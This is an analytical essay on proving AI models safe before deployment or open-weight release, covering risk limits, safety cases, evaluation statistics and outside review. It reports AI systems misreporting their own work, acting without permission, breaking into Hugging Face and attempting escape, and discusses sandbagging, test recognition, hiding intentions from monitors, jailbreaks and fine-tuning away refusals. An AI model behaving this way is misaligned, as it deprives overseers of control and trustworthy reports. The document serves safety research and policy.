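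*when is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this objection further. It accepts that releasing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons would lead to deaths. But it concludes that the benefits would probably be greater, because outside researchers could study the models' internals and the public would better understand what AI can do. Its author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would outweigh many deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or doubts that open weights help prevent one, should reach a different conclusion.

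The objection shows that a regulator should consider the benefits lost to delay. It is weaker against restrictions on publishing weights, because doctors could use a hosted model in the meantime. The only benefits lost would be those that require a local copy, such as some research and work with data that can't leave a hospital.

The second premise is that the developer knows the most and gains the most. It has the training records, unreleased versions and test results, and it earns the profits while strangers bear much of the risk. But those profits are also a reason to distrust its proof. Koessler and colleagues warn that although a fixed risk limit stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was acceptable, it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. A developer may also know less than a government does about terrorist groups or the country's stock of vaccines.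 It therefore makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence and someone else to judge it.

Large companies can pay for that evidence more easily than small ones. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A $3 million safety study would have added 50% to that cost, but only 0.3% to the cost of a $1 billion model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that such rules fall hardest on open models. It points out that banks, social media platforms, security companies, fertilizer sellers and DNA suppliers can control harm at later stages.

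Those later controls are valuable, and some protect against every model at once. But some harms have no later control, or only a slow one, as with a new virus that is already spreading. Regulators could reduce the burden on small developers by requiring full proof only for models with dangerous abilities and by paying for shared testing. Being small should not exempt a developer whose model is very dangerous, though.

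The third premise is that other hazardous industries already bear this burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues note that makers of infant cribs often have to show that their products are safe, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that structured safety arguments are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. But publishers do not have to prove that a chemistry textbook will never help a poisoner. The precedent applies to a model only if it is more like a reactor than a textbook, and the capability tests are needed partly to establish this.

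The fourth premise is that the proof is feasible. Critics reply that nobody can prove a negative, and that no number of failed attacks shows that every attack will fail. This objection would defeat a demand for zero risk, but it is less of a problem for a limit such as 1 in 100,000, because the developer then has to support only a claim about how likely the harm is.

Miotti's own criticism of capability tests makes this premise harder to defend. If, as Miotti says, nobody has a complete list of dangerous scenarios or reliable tests for them, developers can't use those tests to prove safety either. Miotti accepts this, and would allow the most powerful systems only inside a single international institution, once it had compelling evidence that they were safe. Until such evidence exists, requiring developers to prove safety is in practice a ban, so supporters of the requirement have to justify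 banning these systems.

Requiring affirmative safety is most justified when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with known dangerous abilities, because a mistake is permanent and the developer can offer hosted access instead. For a minor update to a hosted model, a full proof would often not be worth the effort.

### What drug and nuclear regulators can prove

Drug regulators address the complaint about proving a negative by requiring companies to show that a difference is small enough rather than nonexistent. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that the body absorbs it in nearly the same way as the original. Regulators start by assuming that the two drugs differ too much, and the company must then show that the generic's average absorption is very likely between 80% and 125% of the original's.

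*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) puts the error rate of these tests near 5%, so a copy just outside the range would pass about one time in twenty. A small or careless study usually fails because its result is too uncertain. If regulators had to prove that the copy was different, the same poor study would help the company. An AI regulator could apply this approach to dangerous abilities by requiring a developer to show that its model improves a novice's results by less than a stated amount.

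The rules would also need to limit retests. If a developer can retest a model whenever it fails, the chance of passing wrongly rises above 5%. That chance also grows when a developer submits many versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are all slightly too dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Lowering each version's chance to 0.5% reduces the overall chance to about 5%, so a regulator that expects frequent updates needs a stricter test for each one.

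Regulators of new drugs weigh benefits against harm, so they may accept side effects in a cancer treatment that they would never accept in a headache pill. Weighing the two is harder for a general-purpose model, because one person may use it to design a vaccine and another to design a weapon. Researchers in a drug trial also mainly observe patients who take the drug as directed. The main danger from a restricted model comes from people trying to misuse it, and many of the victims would never have used the model themselves.

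Trials are also poor at finding very rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people will have it. By the same arithmetic, an AI developer would need 300,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 1 in 100,000, so it has to estimate the risk from smaller events that it can test.

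Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by breaking it into steps. Suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses cooling once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues write that the US limit for core damage, which a loss of cooling could cause, is also once in 10,000 years.

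US regulators set another limit, which is that the risk of death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If those other risks killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million a year. The comparison gives the public a reason for the limit, which a figure such as 1 in 100,000 doesn't provide by itself.

Wasil and colleagues present these figures as requirements that plants must meet, but Koessler and colleagues quote the US regulator as saying that it uses its safety goals to decide whether plants in general need new rules. This weakens the precedent for making each developer prove that it meets a numerical limit, although reactor builders must still satisfy the regulator before they can operate.

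AI developers can't easily calculate combined risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, because an attacker will search for wording that gets past all of them. If a classifier and a model's own refusals each miss one dangerous request in 100, their combined failure rate could be much higher than 1 in 10,000. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* adds that the worst accident in mature industries falls far short of human extinction, and that the systems those industries assess cannot actively subvert the assessment. An AI model might behave well during a test only because it recognises the test.

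Even a good limit on the risk from each reactor doesn't limit the total risk from all of them. If 400 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, we should expect one such accident about every 25 years. An AI regulator would face the same problem with many models, and would find them harder to count once people had altered published weights.

### Limits that people have proposed

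Wasil and colleagues illustrate their proposal with probabilities. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly base their thresholds on a model's abilities instead, because they think estimates of likelihood are too uncertain to set a clear limit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), lets the companies that sign it set their own limits.

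| Proposal | Kind of harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wasil and colleagues | Major misinformation, widespread discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wasil and colleagues | Concentration of power, economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |
| Raman and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and manuals |
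| Raman and colleagues | Cyberattacks | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and attackers' methods outpace defences |
| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk that a company identifies | A clear and measurable limit that the company sets and justifies |

Wasil and colleagues offer their numbers only as examples and do not state a period for them, so it is unclear how strict they are. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each release and companies made 500 releases a year, the yearly chance of a disaster could reach 0.5%. If it applied to the whole industry for a year, each company would need a far stricter limit.

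Raman and colleagues use the word "substantially", which leaves room for judgement. They define a substantial increase as more than detectable, and suggest that a 10% gain in a measure such as accuracy could be detectable without being significant. A 10% gain in accuracy is not the same as a 10% rise in risk, but a series of such gains could add up. They try to prevent this by rejecting comparisons of each open-weight release with the last, which they call a "slippery slope". They also treat small gains as a reason to test further.

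They want an extra safety margin for open weights. If the danger begins when a model matches a human expert, the limit might be halfway to that level. They would also set a lower limit for biological weapons than for hacking, since software companies can issue a fix much faster than a country can build physical defences.

How a regulator treats uncertainty may matter as much as the limit it sets. Suppose it allows a model to raise novices' success rate by up to 10 percentage points. A study estimates an increase of 5 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3 to a rise of 13. The model passes if the regulator compares the 5-point estimate with the limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues describe both rules, and say that a range that includes the limit should lead to a larger study. Using the upper end puts the burden of proof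 on the developer, as the rule for generic drugs does.

Whoever sets the limits must also decide whether to count safeguards. The browser attack that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra probably meets the first half of the cyber limit, but OpenAI sells the model with safeguards that block most such work. Raman and colleagues would ignore safeguards for some limits because, when they wrote, jailbreaks could easily defeat nearly all safeguards. Some have since become much harder to defeat, so safeguards should now count for something when a model is hosted, but still for little when its weights are published.

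Koessler and colleagues combine the two approaches. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which model abilities would exceed it, and mainly use those abilities to decide whether it needs more safeguards. Abilities are easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, but outsiders can use the chosen risk level to check whether the company's limits on abilities are sensible. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set that risk level.

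Companies have mostly skipped the first step, which is defining how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers usually set capability limits where established industries would state an acceptable level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% for defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could verify.

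For example, before OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that was below OpenAI's High level for biology and cybersecurity. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI thus relied on both a capability limit and a small marginal risk, without giving a probability of harm. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the standard in this approach keeps changing and that no outside body oversees it. It adds that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

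## Evidence that a model is safe enough to offer

Once a regulator or company has set a limit on risk, the developer has to show that its model stays below that limit. Other hazardous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The setting matters because the same model could have a good safety case when offered through a monitored API and none once its weights are public.

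### From a broad claim to evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that offering a model through an API will not cause a catastrophe. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until it has evidence for each. The developer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if no tester got a complete attack plan out of the model, that supports the claim only if the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and the developer has to give reasons for believing they were.

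*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for building a safety case. A company that wants to host a model with strong hacking skills would first describe the whole system it plans to use, including the filters and the staff who review flagged conversations. It would then define "catastrophe" as a set of specific outcomes, such as a user shutting down a power grid or the weights leaving the company's servers. Next it would justify its assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that customers who fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.

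It would then divide the system into parts small enough to study, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it, and estimate the chance that each part alone could cause one of the outcomes. The last step covers harm that several parts could cause together, which tests of a single copy would miss.

The developer can estimate a probability for each claim and combine the probabilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an overall limit for a fixed period, after which the developer would need a new assessment. If the developer names five outcomes and shows that each has a probability below 0.03%, the total could still reach almost 0.15% and exceed the limit. The total also leaves out any outcome that nobody thought of, however likely it is.

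### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

The same framework sorts safety arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Testers work out a plan someone might follow to do harm with the model, then design proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do for the plan to work. For a biological weapon, one task might be to find out why an experiment with a harmless virus failed. If the model still fails after further training on examples of the task, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the real plan either.

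An inability argument still holds if someone steals a model's weights, at least until better tools or more training make it more capable. But OpenAI can no longer make this argument about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, because it has rated them Critical.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and claims that the measures around it prevent the harm. The developer assumes that some users, and some copies of the model, will use the best strategy available to them for causing harm, and asks a red team to find that strategy and try it. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring on a hosted model all support this argument, but it fails if the model runs without them.

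A developer making a trustworthiness argument claims that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. The developer has to address distribution shift, where real use differs from the tests, and black swans, rare inputs that set off very bad behaviour. Suppose one conversation in a million sets off such behaviour. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations.

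OpenAI had trouble showing that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough to offer, and cancelled its release in September 2026. Citing a Wall Street Journal interview, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

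A deference argument relies on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. The developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy and at least as reliable as human experts. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated investigators examine alerts about OpenAI's models, and that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. An adviser trained much like the model it judges might share that model's faults, so this argument can't replace the other three.

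Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers to move from arguments based on inability towards arguments based on deference as models become more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

### Outputs, internals, training and the company itself

Regulators who require affirmative safety would need to know what evidence to ask for. Wasil and colleagues list three kinds of technical evidence, as well as evidence about the developer's own working practices.

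Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs. It is more convincing when the tests are more numerous, more varied and closer to real use. In one method, called sandwiching, a novice helps train the model by rating its answers, and an expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task or only to give answers the novice liked.

Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. A developer could train two models to give identical answers for different reasons, with one following instructions only when there are signs that it is being watched. If the developer's tools can tell the two apart from their internal activity alone, outsiders have some reason to trust the tools' results on a new model. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no case where research on how models work in detail had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument. OpenAI and Anthropic now read activations to catch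 dangerous answers. This is useful, but recognising a dangerous subject is easier than establishing what goal a model is pursuing.

Developmental evidence is evidence about how the developer made the model. The most ambitious kind is a mathematical proof that a training method can only produce systems that stay within certain bounds, but nobody has such a proof for a leading model. A more modest kind is records of the training data and of the behaviour the developer rewarded.

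Operational evidence is about the organisation. Wasil and colleagues ask for security good enough to protect the weights, plans for emergencies, and a safety culture that outsiders can assess. International teams already assess safety culture at nuclear plants by watching work on site, interviewing staff and studying past decisions. This evidence can be decisive for a hosted model, because alerts only help if someone at the company is ready to act on them.

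### A worked case for a hosted assistant

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control argument for an invented AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards on, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. Three claims support this:

1. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to large-scale harm.
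2. The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, checks identities, filters requests and answers, bans accounts, and retrains its defences every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

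To measure these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and this time sets the penalty. Experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

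The developer then converts the delay into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p(t)* gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant. In this model, safeguards leave the final chance of success unchanged but make people work longer to reach it, so they reduce risk only if some people give up.

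Suppose 20 novices make an attempt each year, and each one who persists long enough has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, they need 10 weeks, and half of them persist that long. With a protected assistant, jailbreaking adds 15 weeks, and 1 in 20 persists for the full 25. Without an assistant, they need 40 weeks, and 1 in 50 persists that long. The expected number of successes per year is 0.01 with the unprotected assistant, 0.001 with the protected one and 0.0004 with none.

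The protected assistant therefore adds 0.0006 successes a year, compared with 0.0096 for the unprotected one. Its safeguards remove 94% of the added risk. The remaining risk is below a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year but 60 times higher than a limit of 1 in 100,000. To meet the stricter limit, the safeguards would have to make novices almost as slow as they would be without the assistant.

These figures also hold only if the assistant doesn't encourage more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts from 20 to 40, the added risk would rise to 0.0016, nearly three times the first estimate. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption and say that a developer should choose its assumptions cautiously enough to cover such errors. But they warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

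A universal jailbreak that spreads online could cut the 15 weeks to minutes, so the developer keeps testing after release. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because each attempt is slow. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin. That response would be too slow for a fast attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's Zero Energy network in less than a day, so dozens of such attacks could run one after another within the month.

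The example is also hard to apply where a few answers are enough to cause harm, or where there are too many ways to cause harm for one set of requests to represent. Its first claim rules out serious help to experts, which a developer would need separate evidence to show. The third claim rests partly on the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but someone who stole the weights could remove them. Despite these gaps, the example lets a critic dispute a particular assumption and calculate how much difference it makes.

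### What a run of failures can prove

Developers often support an inability claim by reporting that a model failed every test. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, and at that rate about ten of every 1,000 attempts by real attackers would succeed.

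In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempted cyber operations. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. But they were ten operations repeated five times each. If the repeats of each operation always had the same result, the test contained only ten independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 26%.

Even 300 independent trials bound only the average failure rate for requests like the ones tested. An attacker will look for an unusual request that works and then keep using it. A developer can report the random tests as evidence about ordinary use, but to get evidence about attackers, it needs to have people try to break the model.

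Human trials have similar limits. In a randomised trial that appeared in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was about one person, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish.

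The trial doesn't establish that AI gave no help. A rough calculation from the completion figures gives a 95% range for AI's effect from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, and a rise that large would nearly double the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator that allowed completion to rise by up to 10 points could accept this result, but one that allowed only 5 would need a larger trial.

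A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times this trial's total enrollment when both groups are combined, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025 and to novices with limited laboratory time. It is still better evidence about real ability than AISI's finding that models help novices write plans, because these participants had to do the physical work. The two findings are consistent if most novices fail because they lack practical skill, but a later model might be better at teaching it.

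### Weak tests and models that notice them

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or no suitable software. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call training on worked examples the best available check, since a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. But users may later build better scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools) than the testers had. The developer therefore has to argue that such improvements will be small, or promise to test again when they appear.

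*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on how well they justified their elicitation methods. OpenAI got 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%, and five companies got zero. Seven companies scored 10% or less for explaining how later fine-tuning and tools might change a model's abilities.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more safely than it would in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a developer's 300 tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 30 tests measure its ordinary behaviour, and even if all 30 go well, the rate of bad behaviour could still be about 10%.

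The 2025 example safety case answers this worry partly by saying that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. A developer would have to check that again for each new model. OpenAI now advises developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set a limit that blocks further progress if exceeded, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI also advises them to keep the model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that reward the model during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to leave its bad intentions out of that reasoning, where monitors look for them.

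Some failures appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on problems for long periods. When employees began using it, they saw several failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and then let a limited group use the model again. Internal use can provide evidence that short tests don't, but it exposes the company, and possibly others, to the model before that evidence exists.

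### What companies offer as proof

Developers mostly publish their evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't need to argue that the model is unable to hack, so its evidence mainly supports a control argument. For example, the public version completed far fewer exploit tasks than the version for vetted defenders.

That drop is good evidence that the safeguards block a great deal, but weaker evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need to get past them. The card also reports an enormous automated search for jailbreaks. The size of that search shows how much effort went into it, but the risk depends on what it missed. To estimate the probability of harm from such results, a reader would also need to know roughly how many people will try to get past the safeguards, how long they will persist and how much damage each success would do, all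 of which the 2025 example requires.

Companies' safety policies mostly don't specify in advance which results would be good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the twelve policies against 65 criteria, with overall scores from 8% to 34%. No company scored above 25% for proving that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own standard, or above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Amazon scored highest for proving its security measures, at 50%, because it uses formal mathematical methods to verify some of them.

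These scores cover written policies but not system cards, so a company may have better evidence than its policy promises. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Even so, they reveal a weakness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. It doesn't give a figure for what is sufficient, so OpenAI can decide that after it has seen the results.

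A company can use that freedom cautiously, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A dangerous model that users liked would be a harder test of OpenAI's process.

### Who marks the work

Developers usually have their own committees judge their evidence. The LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists councils at Google DeepMind that approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It also lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders. Those leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decisions. Committee members know the models well, but they work for companies that lose money when a release is late.

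Internal audit and outside review add less independence than one might expect. Seven of the twelve companies don't mention internal audit of AI risk in their policies. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so it could pass even if those procedures had led to a wrong conclusion. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

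Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest putting models "on trial". One team would write the safety case, another would write a risk case arguing that the model is dangerous, and the evaluator would weigh both. The second team would help find gaps that the developer has no reason to look for. It would need access to the same evidence, though, and the kind of access it gets limits what it can find.

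| What assessors get | What they can check | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Whether they can get past the safeguards | What the model can do without them |
| A version with safeguards off | Its dangerous abilities | Whether more training would bring out others |
| Fine-tuning access or the weights | Abilities after more training and, with the weights, internal activity | How the developer trained the model and protects it |
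| Training records, incident logs and interviews with staff | Whether test questions were in the training data, and how staff handled alerts | Whether the records are complete |

If AISI had been limited to querying the model, its Zero Energy tests might have measured mostly refusals. An assessor checking an inability claim needs to fine-tune the model, because the argument depends on the model failing even after training. Cognitive evidence requires access to activations, and developmental and operational evidence require the company's records.

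Giving outside assessors a model's weights creates another chance for someone to steal them. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, but then they depend on the developer for computing time and working tools. A regulator could require the developer to provide both and to publish any limits on what the assessors could see.

Access to a company's internal systems has already helped evaluators find vulnerabilities. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. Querying the public version of a model would have been a poor way to find them.

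### Safety cases before training

The 2023 proposal calls for proof of minimal risk before release, but a model that can act on other computers may do harm before then. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

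OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. Such a rule gives a safety case something outsiders can check, because an auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses computing equal to an estimated 20% of the computing it covers.

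In September another model got limited internet access through a badly configured system, and OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. On 29 September it published guidelines on the evidence developers should gather for frontier training. They cover the model's behaviour, the sandboxes that contain it, and live monitoring that can stop a run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

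The guidelines also ask for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi thought that full compliance would be a large improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on lists of known risks. He also wanted developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would make the evidence more informative, since 100 blocked escape attempts show that the model repeatedly tried to escape, as well as that the sandbox stopped it.

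OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines, with tighter security and no internet access. It was still developing its framework for safety cases, so the decision to restart was probably based more on containment than on a complete argument. METR and Redwood announced their findings three weeks later. The findings show that OpenAI's own checks had missed weaknesses in the containment, but not that a model could have escaped.

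By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before it reached customers. During training, the safety argument relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't yet know how the model will behave. As access to the model widens, the argument depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on the controls in the product.

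*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed similar checkpoints for a project run by the US government, which would need an affirmative safety case before each new stage. Technical experts on a board would decide whether to continue, and Congress would authorize them to stop the training of a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk, so that the people managing the risk would not also measure it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

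## Evidence needed before publishing weights

A safety case for a hosted model can rely on filters, account bans and staff who respond to alerts. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't count on any of these. The developer has to show that the model would be safe enough even if someone tried to make it dangerous.

### The worst version someone could make

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Publishing filters along with a model doesn't help much, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

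Researchers are developing ways to trace copies of published models, for example by hiding an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights. But common changes such as fine-tuning or compressing a model can make current watermarks undetectable, and developers can't recall a copy even if they recognise it.

The claim a developer has to support is therefore about the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights. One way to write it is:

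capability(m) < limit, for every version m in M(B, T)

Here M(B, T) is the set of altered versions that an attacker with budget B could make by date T. A company that hosts its model can set T a few months away and then test again. Published weights will still be available after any T the developer chooses, and attacks usually get cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of training halved every year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in five years. The set also includes versions made with other people's tools. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training, combined with longer reasoning, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised.

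No team can test every version of a model that attackers could make from its weights. A failed attempt to make the model dangerous gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, so the developer has to argue that the true maximum is not much higher.

### Training a dangerous version on purpose

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before publishing the models, the company tested whether attackers could fine-tune the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

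OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero while general ability stayed much the same, so the safety training would not stop an attacker with these resources.

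For biology, OpenAI then gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with planted errors. The trained model scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On separate tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

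For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, but this barely helped. Neither the original nor the altered model could finish any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching code on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

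This is much better evidence than a refusal test on the released model, because OpenAI gave its imagined attacker a large budget and used its own best training methods. But OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was limited and its tools were simple. It also didn't try putting back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the cyber failures were general problems, such as poor time management or stopping too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of those without changing the weights, so the cyber result could become outdated sooner than the biology one.

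OpenAI did not train rival open models to be dangerous as it had gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error. OpenAI left AI self-improvement, its third risk category, out of the tests because it thought the model was far from the High level. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either of the other two categories.

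### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Removing refusals would matter less if the model had never learned anything dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then removed training documents that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a less strict version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored some harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

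To find out what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

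The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Models with the best existing safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

An attacker could easily afford the computing for this. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle, because the datasets and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make. But if one well-funded group made a more dangerous dataset and posted it online, everyone else could use it for free.

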